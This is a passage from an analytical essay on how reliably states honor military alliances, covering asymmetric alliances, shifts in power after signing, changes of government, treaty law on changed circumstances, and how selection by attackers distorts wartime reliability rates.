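Vague treaty language explains little of the drop. The American formula about acting to meet a common danger appears in the treaties behind only five of the 44 entries. The Arab League's 1950 defense treaty explicitly required members to take all available steps, including armed force, to help a member under attack.

The threshold for taking part in a war could explain more of the drop, but only if allies gave a larger share of their help in forms short of fighting after 1945, because Berkemeier and Fuhrmann apply the same rule for honoring a promise to both periods. Such a shift is plausible for the United States, with its bases, arms deliveries and fleets, but less plausible for Kenya, which the list records as failing Ethiopia in two wars.

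Wars after 1945 tested different kinds of alliances, which explains more of the drop. Many of the tested promises came from large regional organizations or from states with little ability to send an army abroad. Scoring each organization as a single unit makes its record look worse than that of its members. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann also note that few of their cases involve major powers, perhaps because nuclear weapons deterred attacks on those powers and their allies. If so, the postwar rate is least informative about the alliances that matter most to weak states with a strong protector.

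The type of government may matter less than the circumstances, although many of the states in the failed postwar alliances were not democracies. IGCC's *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, a summary of research from the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, attributes reliability to the strategic setting and opportunities to renege, not to domestic institutions. States may also have become less willing to fight for their allies. The best evidence is that states in two-member pacts kept only 5 of 22 promises, a low rate that can't be explained by some members of a large group staying out.

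## Whether major powers abandon weaker allies more often

Leeds (2003) found that in wars from 1816 to 1944, major powers broke their alliance promises more often than other states did, mainly when the partner was a minor power (any state not on the list of major powers). That finding is fragile, and later research on how alliances end seems to point the other way. Asymmetric alliances, those between a major and a minor power, end in violation less often than alliances between equals.

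### What each side gets and risks

Two states of similar strength can ally to combine their armies, but that motive does not explain why a strong state would ally with a weak one. *Trade and asymmetric alliances* points out that the weaker ally often adds little to the stronger one's security and may draw it into a war.

James Morrow argued in *Alliances and Asymmetry* (1991) that stronger and weaker allies exchange different things. The weaker state gains security, the ability to preserve settlements it wants to keep. The stronger state gains what Morrow called autonomy, the freedom to pursue changes it wants. Miyaoka explains in *A Review of the Autonomy-Security Trade-off Model* that autonomy can take the form of military bases or control over the ally's foreign and domestic policy. The 1960 treaty between the United States and Japan follows this pattern, committing the United States to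 defend Japan and granting it the use of bases there. Commerce can also give a strong state reason to protect its trading partners from other states and from internal conflict.

Morrow expected asymmetric alliances to last longer because a minor power that grows weaker can still provide the same harbors and airfields, whereas two equals have to divide the benefits again if one grows weaker. He tested his theory on 164 alliances formed between 1815 and 1965 and found that asymmetric ones did last longer. D. Scott Bennett, who studied 207 alliances from 1816 to 1984, reported that key elements of Morrow's theory affected duration as expected. But Leeds and Savun (2006), in *Premature Alliance Termination*, say that Bennett's analysis did not support the specific claim about asymmetric alliances.

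Miyaoka argues that the trade between security and autonomy is less simple than Morrow supposed. Since 1948 the United States has expected its junior allies to contribute to defense as well as provide bases. Japan has raised its military spending in most decades since the 1960s and sent forces to support American operations in the Indian Ocean and Iraq. Yet the area of the American bases in Japan hardly changed between the mid-1970s and the mid-2010s, so Japan contributed more to security and got little autonomy back. But Japan's government also sees a benefit in the bases. It regards the American troops as a tripwire, because an attacker would probably kill some of them at the outset and so bring the United States into the war.

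Major and minor powers also face different consequences for breaking their word. A major power that deserts a small ally may lose bases and influence, but it can still defend itself, and other small states may still want its protection. A minor power that deserts its protector may have no other protector. It can lose protection even without deserting an ally in war. In 1985 New Zealand refused a visit by an American destroyer that might have carried nuclear weapons, and in 1986 the United States suspended its security obligations to New Zealand under ANZUS.

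Weak allies have some leverage. South Korea began a secret nuclear weapons program in the 1970s, after President Nixon withdrew an American division, and Washington had to press it to stop. Henry lists nuclear proliferation, hedging, bargaining and ending the alliance among the ways a state may respond to an unreliable ally.

### Major powers at war, 1816 to 1944

In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, Leeds accounted for this difference by including major-power status in her model. With other factors held constant, major powers were about 11 percentage points more likely than minor powers to violate a commitment. The average violation rate was 25 percent, so if major and minor powers had made equal numbers of the decisions, major powers would have violated roughly 30 percent of their commitments and minor powers roughly 20 percent.

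Leeds also compared pairs of allies to see whom the major powers let down. Major powers broke their promises to minor powers more often than the norm, while minor powers were more likely than the norm to keep their promises to major powers. Pairs of equals, whether both strong or both weak, did not differ from the norm. This fits the idea that states' behavior depends on the consequences of breaking a promise, which are mildest for a strong state with a weak partner and most severe for a weak state with a strong one.

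Another possible explanation is that major powers in asymmetric alliances make promises that are harder to keep. A major power's promise to a small ally often means sending an army to fight another major power, while a small state may only have to stay neutral or fight beside an ally whose troops are already on its soil. Minor powers would then have the better record even if both sides took their promises equally seriously.

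Leeds found the major-power result the least robust in her study. It weakens when she defines democracy more strictly, possibly because the strict definition moves some reliable major powers into the undemocratic group and so makes undemocratic major powers look more reliable. No democratic major power violated an alliance in her sample, so the data cannot show whether a powerful democracy is less reliable than a small one. Zero violations is also weaker evidence of reliability when there are few cases. A state that breaks a quarter of its promises has about a 6 percent chance of keeping ten in a row (0.75¹⁰). The count also leaves out Munich, where France deserted Czechoslovakia.

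The result also disappears when a continuous measure of power replaces the list of major powers. If desertion became more likely with every increase in the stronger side's power, a continuous measure should pick that up. Leeds's results show at most that states classed as major powers behaved differently from others. The difference may come from something other than the gap in power between the allies, such as having interests in many regions and so more promises to keep at once. Flaws in the capability score could also be hiding a real effect of the gap. Either way, we can't calculate from these results how much less reliable a protector becomes when it goes from ten times its ally's strength to a hundred times.

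The result also depends on which treaties are counted. Leeds did not count non-aggression pacts, yet some of the clearest betrayals of weak states were violations of these pacts. Germany, for example, signed one with Denmark in May 1939 and occupied the country in April 1940.

### How unequal alliances end

Leeds and Savun extended the study of asymmetric alliances past 1945 but asked a different question. They followed 304 bilateral alliances formed between 1816 and 1989 until 2001 and recorded how each one ended. In 47 percent of the alliances, one partner was a major power and the other was not. Violation ended 105 of the 304 alliances, and 75 ended when the partners replaced them with alliances that had different obligations. Another 47 ran to their scheduled end, 33 ended because a member lost its independence to an outsider, and the remaining 44 had not ended in any of these ways.

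In a statistical model that estimates the risk of each kind of ending as an alliance ages, the risk of violation was 59 percent lower in asymmetric alliances than in alliances between equals. As a hypothetical example, if alliances between equals had a 5 percent risk of violation each year, about 40 percent would end that way within ten years. Asymmetric alliances would have a yearly risk of about 2 percent, and about 19 percent would end in violation within ten years.

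This does not contradict Leeds's earlier finding, because an alliance can survive a broken promise. Leeds and Savun counted a treaty as continuing if the governments confirmed that it was still in force, even if one of them had failed to honor it. Kenya did not actively take part when its ally Ethiopia fought Somalia in 1977–78, but the two governments reaffirmed their pact afterward, so Kenya's inaction does not count as a violation. A weak state with no other possible protector has good reason to forgive one that failed it. Such forgiveness could partly explain the low rate of violation in asymmetric alliances.

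Leeds and Savun also did not try to determine which partner was to blame for a violation, since each side has an incentive to accuse the other. Their 59 percent therefore cannot show whether strong partners behaved better than weak ones. They measured inequality as of the alliance's start, using only two values, so their results also do not show the effect of a widening gap.

### The terms a weak state can obtain

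A state that doubts its ally can ask for clauses that discourage desertion, such as joint military planning or a link between the defense promise and trade. In *Reputation, Symmetry, and Alliance Design* (2012), Michaela Mattes studied such clauses in bilateral alliances from 1919 to 2001 and found them mainly in alliances between equals. She attributes this to bargaining power. An equal can refuse to sign without the clauses, while a weak state that needs protection usually has to accept what the stronger side offers. The states with the most reason to fear abandonment are therefore the least able to guard against it in the treaty.

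Turney's 2017 dissertation on bilateral alliances from 1815 to 2003, *Putting Power on Paper*, reports what looks like the opposite result. She found that asymmetric alliances provide for peacetime military cooperation more often, and in greater depth, than alliances between equals. Her explanation is that the weak state wants a security guarantee and the major power wants a way to project its foreign policy. If she is right, a base or a joint command in an unequal alliance may be there because the strong state wanted it.

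Different periods and measures may explain some of the disagreement between Mattes and Turney. But even if a weak state obtains such arrangements, they may not make its ally more reliable. Leeds and Savun expected alliances with close peacetime military cooperation to end in violation less often, but found that they did so more often. They had no clear explanation, though they suggest that some partners fall out over the arrangements before these are fully working. Linking the alliance to cooperation on other matters looks more useful, since it was associated with a 62 percent lower risk of violation. Formal ratification made no difference to that risk.

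### Hungary in 1956

Hungary had two treaties with the Soviet Union when its people rose against their communist government in October 1956. They were a bilateral treaty of mutual assistance from 1948 and the Warsaw Pact of 1955, whose members promised to respect each other's independence and not to interfere in each other's internal affairs.

Soviet troops entered Budapest on October 24, 1956, a day after the uprising began, and pulled back at the end of the month. On October 30 Moscow said it was ready to negotiate about its troops in Hungary, but the Soviet leaders changed their minds the next day. On November 1 Imre Nagy, the Hungarian prime minister, announced that Hungary was leaving the Warsaw Pact and becoming neutral, and on November 4 the Soviet army attacked in force. About 2,500 Hungarians died and some 200,000 fled the country. The government that Moscow installed under János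 Kádár hanged Nagy in 1958.

Moscow had two legal arguments. It said that Kádár's government had asked for help, and the Warsaw Pact had a twenty-year term with no provision for leaving in its second year. The first argument is weak, because Kádár's government owed its existence to the invasion it claimed to have requested. The second is stronger, but a state's attempt to leave a treaty early does not give its ally the right to invade.

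Morrow's trade, in which a weaker state gives up some autonomy for protection, helps explain why the Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956. The Soviet Union wanted Hungary's obedience and the use of its territory, and Nagy was withdrawing both. Hungary's protector attacked it rather than abandoning it, and already had troops in the country under the alliance.

Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data count the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956 as a violation of both the 1948 Soviet-Hungarian treaty and the Warsaw Pact. Under Leeds and Savun's rules, the 1948 treaty probably survived, because Kádár's government continued to recognize it. Their study excludes the Warsaw Pact because it had more than two members. Soviet troops stayed in Hungary until 1991, but under such rules an alliance that one side holds together by force can look stable.

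### The end of the Taiwan treaty

The United States gave Taiwan the year's notice required to end their defense treaty because President Carter wanted full relations with the People's Republic of China, partly as a counterweight to the Soviet Union, and Beijing's conditions included ending the treaty. Carter announced the change on December 15, 1978, a few hours after Taiwan's president, Chiang Ching-kuo, learned of it.

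The strain on the alliance was much older. Henry quotes a 1961 State Department memo that noted "a wide discrepancy" between the American and Taiwanese readings of the treaty and warned that the United States might have to run a serious risk of war or back away from "a real or implied commitment". Washington gave up the commitment in 1978, in peacetime, when doing so was far less damaging than it would have been during an attack.

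Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued to stop Carter from ending the defense treaty with Taiwan, arguing that a president could not end a treaty without Congress. They won before a trial judge but lost on appeal, and in December 1979 the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without ruling on whether he could. Congress had more success with legislation. The Taiwan Relations Act of April 1979 provides for sales of defensive arms to Taiwan and calls any attempt to settle its future by force a matter of "grave concern", but it does not commit the United States to fight.

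Withdrawal from a treaty with no fixed term and a one-year exit clause is hard to classify. Leeds and Savun record a violation when a party abrogates an alliance before its scheduled end, but such a treaty has no obvious scheduled end. Counts of whether allies honor their commitments in war omit these withdrawals altogether. For a weak ally, this may be a more realistic danger than abandonment in war, because a government that foresees a burdensome obligation can leave beforehand without being recorded as a violator.

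How other allies react also affects how much a strong state loses by abandoning one. Nancy Bernkopf Tucker and Bonnie Glaser, whom Henry cites, wrote in 2011 that abandoning Taiwan in a war with China could deal "a fatal blow" to the alliance with Japan. Henry disputes the assumption behind such warnings, that allies always want to see loyalty. He argues that they look for evidence that the strong state's interests match their own. The events of 1978 fit his argument fairly well. Japan, Australia, New Zealand, the Philippines and Thailand had all recognized Beijing before the United States did, so they had little reason to treat the American decision as a betrayal. However, the United States withdrew lawfully and in peacetime, so the case is weak evidence of how these allies would have reacted to desertion in war.

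### Doubts about American guarantees

The treaties that protect the main American allies today have exit clauses much like the one in Taiwan's former treaty. Either side can leave the treaties with Japan, South Korea and the Philippines on a year's notice, and a NATO member can leave on the same terms. Since December 2023 a statute has barred the president from taking the United States out of NATO without the consent of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. The statute does not cover the Asian treaties, and the courts have not settled the question Goldwater raised of whether a president can end a treaty without congressional approval.

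Current doubts come more from the president's statements than from these clauses. Turney describes the alarm in 2016 when Donald Trump, then a candidate, suggested that the United States would not automatically honor its commitments to European allies. In March 2025, as president, he said of NATO members that fall short on military spending that he was "not going to defend them". He also complained that the treaty with Japan obliged the United States to protect Japan but not the reverse. That is true of fighting, but Japan provides bases in exchange. In June 2025 the NATO allies agreed to raise defense and related spending to 5 percent of national income by 2035, and the summit declaration reaffirmed collective defense.

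In January 2026 Trump demanded control of Greenland, a territory of America's ally Denmark, and threatened tariffs on Denmark and seven other European countries that opposed him. Within days he ruled out force and dropped the tariff threat. In its National Defense Strategy that month, the Pentagon called on European allies and South Korea to take the main responsibility for their own defense, with more limited American support. Neither step ended a treaty, but allies that depend on American forces have to plan for how much help they would actually receive.

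The historical rates are a poor guide to how such a test would turn out. The clean record of democratic major powers in Leeds's sample comes mostly from Britain and France, because the United States had hardly any alliances before the 1940s.

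## Power shifts after signing

The terms of a treaty reflect how strong each party is when it signs. A party that later becomes stronger or weaker may no longer want those terms. Leeds found strong evidence of this in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*. In her model, a state whose capability score had changed by 10 percent or more since signing had a 41 percent chance of breaking its promise in war, compared with 6 percent for a state without such a change. Theorists of war have explained why a state that is growing stronger might break an agreement. But states that had become weaker were also unreliable in Leeds's data, and that needs a separate explanation.

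### The commitment problem

Political scientists say a commitment problem exists when states cannot bind themselves to carry out an agreement and may have reason to break it (Powell 2006, *War as a Commitment Problem*). No world police force can make a strong state keep its promises, so an agreement lasts only while each party prefers it to the alternatives.

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gives the standard analysis. Suppose two players can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. If they fight instead, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum, so fighting is worth $30 on average to each. Both therefore do better with any split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31. Because fighting is wasteful, there is nearly always some division that both sides prefer to it, provided they can divide what they disagree about and do not enjoy gambling for its own sake. A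 change in power shifts the range of acceptable divisions but does not eliminate it.

The same reasoning gives a rule for when a state keeps an agreement. Let p be the share of the disputed goods that a state could expect to win by force, c the cost of using force in the same units, and s the share the agreement gives it. The state has no reason to break the agreement as long as

s ≥ p − c

Suppose a treaty splits a territory equally between two states, so s is 0.5, and force would cost either of them 0.1. While they are equally strong, p is 0.5 and force would bring 0.4, so both keep the treaty. If one of them grows until p is 0.65, force would bring it 0.55, so it breaks the treaty. A new treaty that gives it 0.55 would restore the deal, but the other state's share would fall from 0.5 to 0.45 without any fighting. The weaker state can't hope for more than 0.45, and it would accept much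 less if the stronger state insisted, because it could expect only 0.25 from a war (0.35 less the cost of 0.1).

Because using force is costly, a treaty can survive some change in power. In the example, p could rise to 0.6 before the growing state had a reason to break the treaty. If the treaty had given that state only 0.4 at the outset, the least it would accept, any increase in its power would have given it a reason. Holding a weak partner to the worst terms it will accept is therefore risky if that partner may grow stronger. Besides soldiers and money, the cost includes damage to reputation. *Previous commitments & future promises* cites research by Gibler (2008), according to which leaders who violated earlier agreements are less likely to form new alliances.

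In the cases so far, the growth in power was a surprise. If both states can see it coming, the state that expects to decline may prefer to fight at once, while its chances are still even. Fearon modeled this case by having the growing state make a new demand in every period. The other state either accepts the demand or goes to war, and the winner of a war gets everything from then on.

For example, suppose the territory yields 1 unit a year, and each year counts for 90 percent as much as the year before, so 1 unit a year forever is worth 10 units today. The growing state's chance of winning a war will rise from 0.5 this year to 0.65 next year and stay there. The declining state loses 1 unit by fighting a war, which is the same as losing 0.1 a year forever.

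If the declining state fights now, it has an even chance of a prize worth 10, so after the cost of war it can expect 4. If it waits, the growing state will be able to demand 75 percent of the territory from next year on, leaving the declining state 0.25 a year. Even if the growing state gave up the whole territory this year, the declining state would get 1 now and 2.25 from all later years, or 3.25 in total, so it does better by fighting.

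A promise by the growing state to take only 55 percent in later years would prevent this war, but nothing would make the state keep that promise once it had grown. More generally, Powell argues that a temporarily weak state must promise its strong adversary a stream of future benefits, and that if the shift in power is large and rapid enough, the weak state is certain to want to renege once it becomes strong.

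The speed of the change matters as much as its size. If the growing state's chance of winning rose from 0.5 to 0.65 in three yearly steps of 0.05, it could avoid the war with temporary concessions. It could leave the declining state 85 percent of the territory in the first year, 80 percent in the second and 75 percent in the third, and take 75 percent itself from the fourth year on. The declining state would not gain by attacking in any year.

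Powell showed that the same mechanism operates when striking first brings a large advantage and when states bargain over something that is itself a source of power. In the second case, one concession can create the need for another. In the treaty example, suppose that every 0.02 of territory the growing state gains raises its p by 0.01. It would then need 0.60, instead of 0.55, to be satisfied. Powell cites the dispute over Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis as an example. The borderlands that Germany gained in 1938 contained Czechoslovakia's main fortifications, and German troops occupied Prague less than six months later.

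In Fearon's model, neither state hides anything or changes its aims. A government could therefore sign a treaty in good faith and later break it only because its position had improved. A partner's sincerity at signing is thus a poor guide for a weaker party to how that partner will act later.

### Growing and shrinking allies

The bargaining model fits a peace settlement or a border treaty better than an alliance. Allies do not usually divide something under the threat of fighting each other. A state that breaks an alliance generally does so by staying out of its partner's war.

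Changes in the burdens and benefits of an alliance help explain why Leeds found more violations both by states that had gained power and by states that had lost it. In the bargaining model, a declining state should keep its treaty because it has less to gain from force. But decline also makes an ally's promised burden harder to bear. As Leeds and Savun point out, a weaker state can safely undertake fewer military commitments and is less likely to win a war. A state that has gained power can rely more on its own forces and may come to value its freedom of action more than its partner's help. When France withdrew its forces from NATO's integrated command in 1966, its government cited changes in the world since 1949 and the development of its own forces, which by then included nuclear weapons. France remained in the alliance, so a count of broken treaties would not include the withdrawal.

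Leeds also tested whether a change in the ratio of the two allies' capabilities made violation more likely, and found no significant effect. If allies behaved like the rivals in the bargaining model, this ratio should matter most. Perhaps it had no significant effect because a state deciding whether to fight thinks more about its enemies than its ally. If two allies with capability scores of 0.10 and 0.05 each lose a fifth of their power, the ratio is still two to one, but both are in more danger from everyone else. Or the ratio may matter, but the data were too few, or the capability scores too crude, to show it.

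The result should not reassure a weak state whose protector is pulling ahead. If the gap widens because the protector's own score has risen by 10 percent or more, the protector is among the states with a 41 percent chance of violation. The results do not suggest that the wider gap adds to that risk.

A weak state cannot know, when it signs, whether its ally's power will change. If it thinks there is a 20 percent chance of a change before the next war, Leeds's figures imply a 13 percent chance of violation (0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 41). An 80 percent chance of a change implies a 34 percent chance of violation. If her two predictions held for the average state, the overall violation rate she found, about 25 percent, would correspond to a change in roughly half of the cases.

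These figures have weaknesses. The 10 percent threshold puts a state whose power grew by 11 percent in the same class as one whose power doubled. A state's capability score can also fall while its economy and army grow, if other states grow faster. And a state may raise its score by preparing for war. If a state with 6 percent of the world total on all six indicators doubles its share of military personnel, its score rises from 0.06 to 0.07, or by 17 percent. Some of the states whose power had "changed" may therefore only have mobilized. That would weaken the case that the change in power caused the violation, because governments decide whether to mobilize and whether to help an ally in response to the same crisis.

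Leeds's evidence also comes from wars up to 1944. Later counts find that alliances have been less reliable since 1945, so 6 percent may be too low an estimate of how often a state whose power has not changed since signing would break its commitment in a war today.

### Alliances that ended early

Leeds and Savun's study of how alliances ended is a useful check because it extends to 2001 and includes alliances never tested by war.

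For each year of an alliance, Leeds and Savun compared each member's capability score with its score when the alliance began. They recorded a change in power if either member's score had moved by more than 10 percent. Earlier studies by Morrow and Bennett measured changes over five-year periods, which makes slow growth hard to see. A score that rises by 1.5 percent a year grows by about 8 percent in five years, but by about 35 percent in twenty. Leeds and Savun also measured changes in political institutions and in the external threat to each member from the year the alliance began, and they noted when a member formed a new alliance with an outsider.

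They then estimated the risk that an alliance would end in a given year, separately for violation and renegotiation. Their method compares alliances of the same age, because members of older alliances have had more time to change, and a simpler comparison could mistake the effect of age for that of power. The table shows the effects implied by the coefficients in the 2006 version of the study.

| Change since the alliance began | Yearly risk of violation | Yearly risk of renegotiation |
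|---|---|---|
| Power of either member changed by more than 10 percent | 154 percent higher | No clear effect |
| Political institutions of either member changed | 76 percent higher | No clear effect |
| External threat to either member fell by more than 30 percent | No clear effect | 67 percent higher, but uncertain |
| Either member formed a new outside alliance | 119 percent higher | 520 percent higher |

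When Leeds and Savun combined violation and renegotiation into a single risk of early termination, a change in power raised that risk by 88 percent. The conclusion held at thresholds between 5 and 30 percent. The effect of a falling threat, however, was statistically significant only at the threshold they had chosen. They also warned against taking the effect of new alliances at face value, because some governments look for a new partner after deciding to leave the old one.

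In the bargaining example, a shift in power should lead the parties to a new agreement that both prefer to a breach. Among these alliances, however, a shift in power raised the risk of violation and had no clear effect on renegotiation. Commitment problems may be part of the reason, since a growing ally cannot credibly promise not to ask for more later. But Leeds and Savun counted a renegotiation only if it changed the partners' main military obligations. A protector that asked for more bases or money and got them would not appear in the table, even though its weaker partner had made concessions to keep the alliance, as the weaker state does in the example. *Holding Hands While Parting Ways* (2016), a University of Maryland study of treaty revision, argues that alliances are more likely to break down when they fail to address a member's discontent.

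An agreed time limit makes renegotiation easier. Alliances with a specific term were 168 percent more likely to end in renegotiation than others and no more likely to end in violation. A government that expects its power to change can therefore plan to reopen the terms at a fixed date. But a renewal date also gives a stronger partner a regular opportunity to ask for more.

Democratic members and promises to cooperate on matters such as trade, territory or minority rights were associated with a lower risk of violation, even when conditions changed. The model implies a 55 percent lower risk for each member that was a democracy at the start and remained one. Promises to cooperate went with a 62 percent lower risk, which almost exactly offsets the effect of a change in power. Because the effects multiply in this kind of model, an alliance with both such a promise and a change in power had about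 3 percent less risk of violation than an alliance with neither. Inequality between a major and a minor power would offset a change in power almost as well.

Adding a trade clause to a defense treaty does not necessarily make it safe. Leeds and Savun acknowledge that friendly states may be more likely to link several issues in one treaty. If so, the friendship might explain why these treaties are less likely to be broken, and a suspicious pair of states that copied the clause would gain less. Leeds and Savun also exclude alliances of three or more states and treaties that promise only non-aggression, so their findings are little help in predicting how NATO would fare if American power changed.

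The length of an alliance is a poor guide to how it will end. Alliances that ended in violation lasted 8.8 years on average, longer than the 7.9 years for those that ran to their agreed end. Many short alliances were temporary arrangements that did what the partners wanted.

### New governments

Leeds found in a 2003 article that a state was about 24 percentage points more likely to violate an alliance if the way it made policy had changed since signing. In 1917 the new Soviet government renounced all of Russia's alliances, but the war and the revolution had also weakened the country. When power and institutions change together, their effects are hard to separate, especially with few cases.

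A revolution does not necessarily end a state's treaties. In 1991 the Russian government promised to continue the Soviet Union's international agreements, although the country had lost much of its territory, nearly half its population and its ruling party. After a change of regime, Leeds and Savun recorded an alliance as ended only when the new government made that policy explicit.

A state's aims can also change under the same constitution if a new leader relies on different supporters from the last. *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel, 2009) examines such changes alongside the ending of bilateral alliances between 1919 and 2001. Changes in leaders' supporters were associated with early abrogation in nondemocratic states but had no effect on the probability of early termination in democracies.

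Leeds and Savun suggest several reasons why democratic leaders may find it harder to drop a treaty, even though democracies replace their leaders often and might seem the less dependable partners. Other institutions constrain them, established procedures slow down changes of policy, and voters can punish a leader for breaking an agreement. A new ruling group in a dictatorship may face none of these obstacles. For example, Iran's new rulers canceled the Shah's 1959 defense agreement with the United States in November 1979, nine months after the revolution.

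The result for democracies is an average over many changes of government, and in most of them the new government did not want to leave an alliance. A particular president may still end an alliance he inherited, as Carter, a Democrat who succeeded a Republican, did with Taiwan.

### Changed circumstances in law

International lawyers have long debated whether a state may stop performing a treaty because conditions have changed. One principle is *pacta sunt servanda* ("agreements must be kept"). The opposing doctrine, *rebus sic stantibus* ("as things stand"), holds that a treaty binds its parties only while the circumstances in which they agreed to it continue. Leeds and Savun framed their question in these terms in *Terminating Alliances* (2007). They found that both changed conditions and what a state stands to lose by breaking its promise affect whether it abrogates an alliance, which gives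 some support to each principle as a description of how states behave.

The legal doctrine of changed circumstances is narrow. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state invoke a fundamental change that the parties did not foresee to leave a treaty, but only if the original circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent and the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform. A state cannot use the doctrine to escape a treaty that establishes a boundary, or if its own breach caused the change. It must also notify the other parties and normally give them at least three months to object.

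Growth in power alone rarely meets these conditions. A state that has become twice as strong still owes the same duty and can probably perform it more easily. A state in decline has a somewhat better argument, because a promise to send an army may demand far more of it after it has lost half its territory. But that argument is weaker if the parties foresaw the change or could have allowed for it with a time limit or an exit clause.

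The International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, has been cautious about letting states out of treaties because circumstances have changed. In 1961 Iceland agreed that Britain could take disputes about the extension of Icelandic fishing limits to the court. When Iceland extended its limits in 1972 and Britain sued, Iceland argued that changes in fishing and in the law had ended the agreement. The court rejected this argument in 1973 because the dispute was exactly the kind Iceland had agreed the court could hear. In 1997 it also rejected Hungary's attempt to leave a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams on the Danube. Hungary had cited the end of communism, the project's falling economic value and new knowledge about environmental damage. The court said that the stability of treaties required it to accept such pleas only in exceptional cases.

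One of the rare successes came the following year, when the European Court of Justice upheld the European Community's 1991 suspension of trade concessions to Yugoslavia. The Community had acted because of the war there, which involved the collapse of its treaty partner rather than an ordinary shift in power.

A strong state can sometimes escape a treaty's terms without winning the legal argument. The Treaty of Paris of 1856, which ended the Crimean War, barred Russia from keeping a war fleet or naval arsenals on the Black Sea. France and Britain had won that war and backed the terms. In the autumn of 1870, while France was losing a war against Prussia, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by these clauses because other states had broken the treaty and circumstances had changed. Britain protested, and the powers met in London in January 1871. They declared that no state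 could free itself from a treaty without the consent of the other parties, and Russia signed the declaration. In March the other parties agreed to end the restrictions on Russia's fleet.

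## Alliances that war never tests

A reliability rate covers only the alliances that an enemy chose to test. A government planning an attack usually cares whether its victim's allies will fight. If it prefers victims whose allies seem unlikely to fight, allies will break their promises more often than they would if alliances were tested at random. Political scientists call this a selection effect, because the cases they observe differ systematically from the ones they do not.

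### How attackers choose

The political scientist Alastair Smith argued in 1995 that before attacking, a government estimates how likely the target's ally is to join the war. If the ally seems likely to fight, the government usually doesn't attack, so the alliance is never tested. The government attacks when the ally seems unlikely to fight, and that ally often stays out, which scholars record as a violation.

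Suppose an attacker would beat its victim 70 percent of the time alone and 30 percent of the time if the ally fought, and that war costs it half the value of what it wants. If q is the chance that the ally fights, attacking pays only when

0.7 − 0.4q > 0.5

which means that q must be below 0.5. An attacker that could judge q perfectly would therefore test only allies who were more likely to stay out than to fight. If the values of q were spread evenly from 0 to 1, allies would be willing to fight half the time on average, but in the wars that happened they would fight only a quarter of the time.

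Attackers sometimes misjudge whether an ally will fight. Hitler had seen Britain and France give way at Munich and doubted that they would fight for Poland in 1939, but both declared war two days after he invaded. Cases in which an ally kept its promise to the victim of an attack occur mainly because the attacker made this kind of mistake or thought it could beat the ally too.

The distortion can be large. Suppose that members would honor 90 of 100 alliances and desert in the other 10. If attackers strike 5 percent of the reliable alliances and half of the unreliable ones, war tests an average of 4.5 reliable alliances and 5 unreliable ones. The wartime record would then show promises kept in 4.5 of 9.5 cases, or 47 percent, even though members would honor 90 percent of all the alliances.

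The gap depends on how much more likely attackers are to strike an unreliable alliance than a reliable one. In this example, they are ten times as likely. The recorded odds of reliability are the true odds divided by that ratio, so true odds of 9 to 1 become recorded odds of 0.9 to 1. Selection can therefore make a high rate look much lower without any change in how allies behave.

But 47 percent would still be the right figure for a state already under attack, because the 90 percent describes the typical alliance on an ordinary day, including those that no one will ever attack.

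### Evidence that attackers pick weak alliances

If Smith is right, allies should desert the original target of a war more often than they desert other participants, because the attacker chose only that state. In her 2003 article on wars up to 1944, Leeds found that allies of the original target were more likely to break their promises. The effect shrank once she accounted for observable signs of unreliability, such as a change in an ally's power or political institutions since signing.

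That is roughly what one would expect if attackers looked at the same signs. But it may also be because the target of an attack is often losing when its ally has to decide, and a promise to join a losing side is harder to keep than a promise to join an attacker that planned the war and perhaps consulted its allies beforehand. Allies would then desert original targets more often even if attackers never considered alliances.

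Because attackers seem to use visible signs, scholars can correct for part of the bias. Leeds estimates separate violation rates for states whose power had changed since signing and states whose power had not. These estimates fit her overall rate of 25 percent if power had changed in about half of the tested cases. If it had changed in only a fifth of all alliances in force, tested or not, the same estimates would give a violation rate of 13 percent. Scholars cannot correct in this way for what attackers learned from spies or private conversations.

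Weak alliances may also fail before any war begins. *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation* combines a game-theoretic model with data on military disputes that challengers started against members of defensive alliances. Less reliable alliances deterred fewer disputes, but disputes involving them were less likely to escalate, because a state that doubts its ally tends to make concessions, as Czechoslovakia did in 1938, instead of risking war. The study uses recent shifts in military capabilities as a proxy for challengers' doubts about an alliance. This is a weakness, since a state that has become militarily weaker has reason to concede even if it trusts its ally.

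Concessions of this kind remove broken promises from the wartime record and so work against Smith's effect. In the example of 100 alliances, suppose that attackers only threaten at first, and that 60 percent of threats against reliable alliances lead to war but only 20 percent of those against unreliable ones do. The record would then contain 2.7 kept promises and 1 broken one, a rate of 73 percent. The rate would return to 90 percent only if threats against reliable alliances were ten times as likely to lead to war as threats against unreliable ones.

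States can also prepare for desertion. According to *International reputation and alliance portfolios* (2019), an unreliable ally may leave a state more vulnerable than no ally at all, because states often spend less on their own forces when they count on an ally's. States with unreliable allies respond by diversifying their alliances, which may discourage some attackers. If a state with three doubtful treaties instead of one is attacked anyway, it adds three cases to the count of alliances tested by war.

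### How few alliances wars have tested

The room for selection depends on how many alliances never faced a test, which Storm has calculated for defense alliances. Of the 104 in force at some point between 1816 and 1944, 53 percent faced at least one war that triggered them, compared with only 19 percent of the 178 in force between 1945 and 2003. Only five of the 19 US defense alliances in the later period were tested, and NATO was not one of the five.

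These shares set limits on the true rate. The rate would be lowest if every untested alliance would have failed, and highest if every one would have held. The table applies the rates for defense pacts from Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data. Its figures are approximate because those rates count each test separately, and some alliances faced several.

| | 1816–1944 | 1945–2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Defense alliances in force | 104 | 178 |
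| Alliances tested, approximately | 55 | 34 |
| Share honored when tested | 61% | 14% |
| True rate if no untested alliance would have held | 33% | 3% |
| True rate if every untested alliance would have held | 80% | 84% |

Before 1945, wars tested more than half of all defense alliances, which limits how much selection can have raised or lowered the rate. Even in the most favorable case, attackers were only about 2.4 times as likely to test an unreliable alliance as a reliable one. After 1945, selection could have had such a large effect that we can learn almost nothing about the typical alliance from the wartime record alone.

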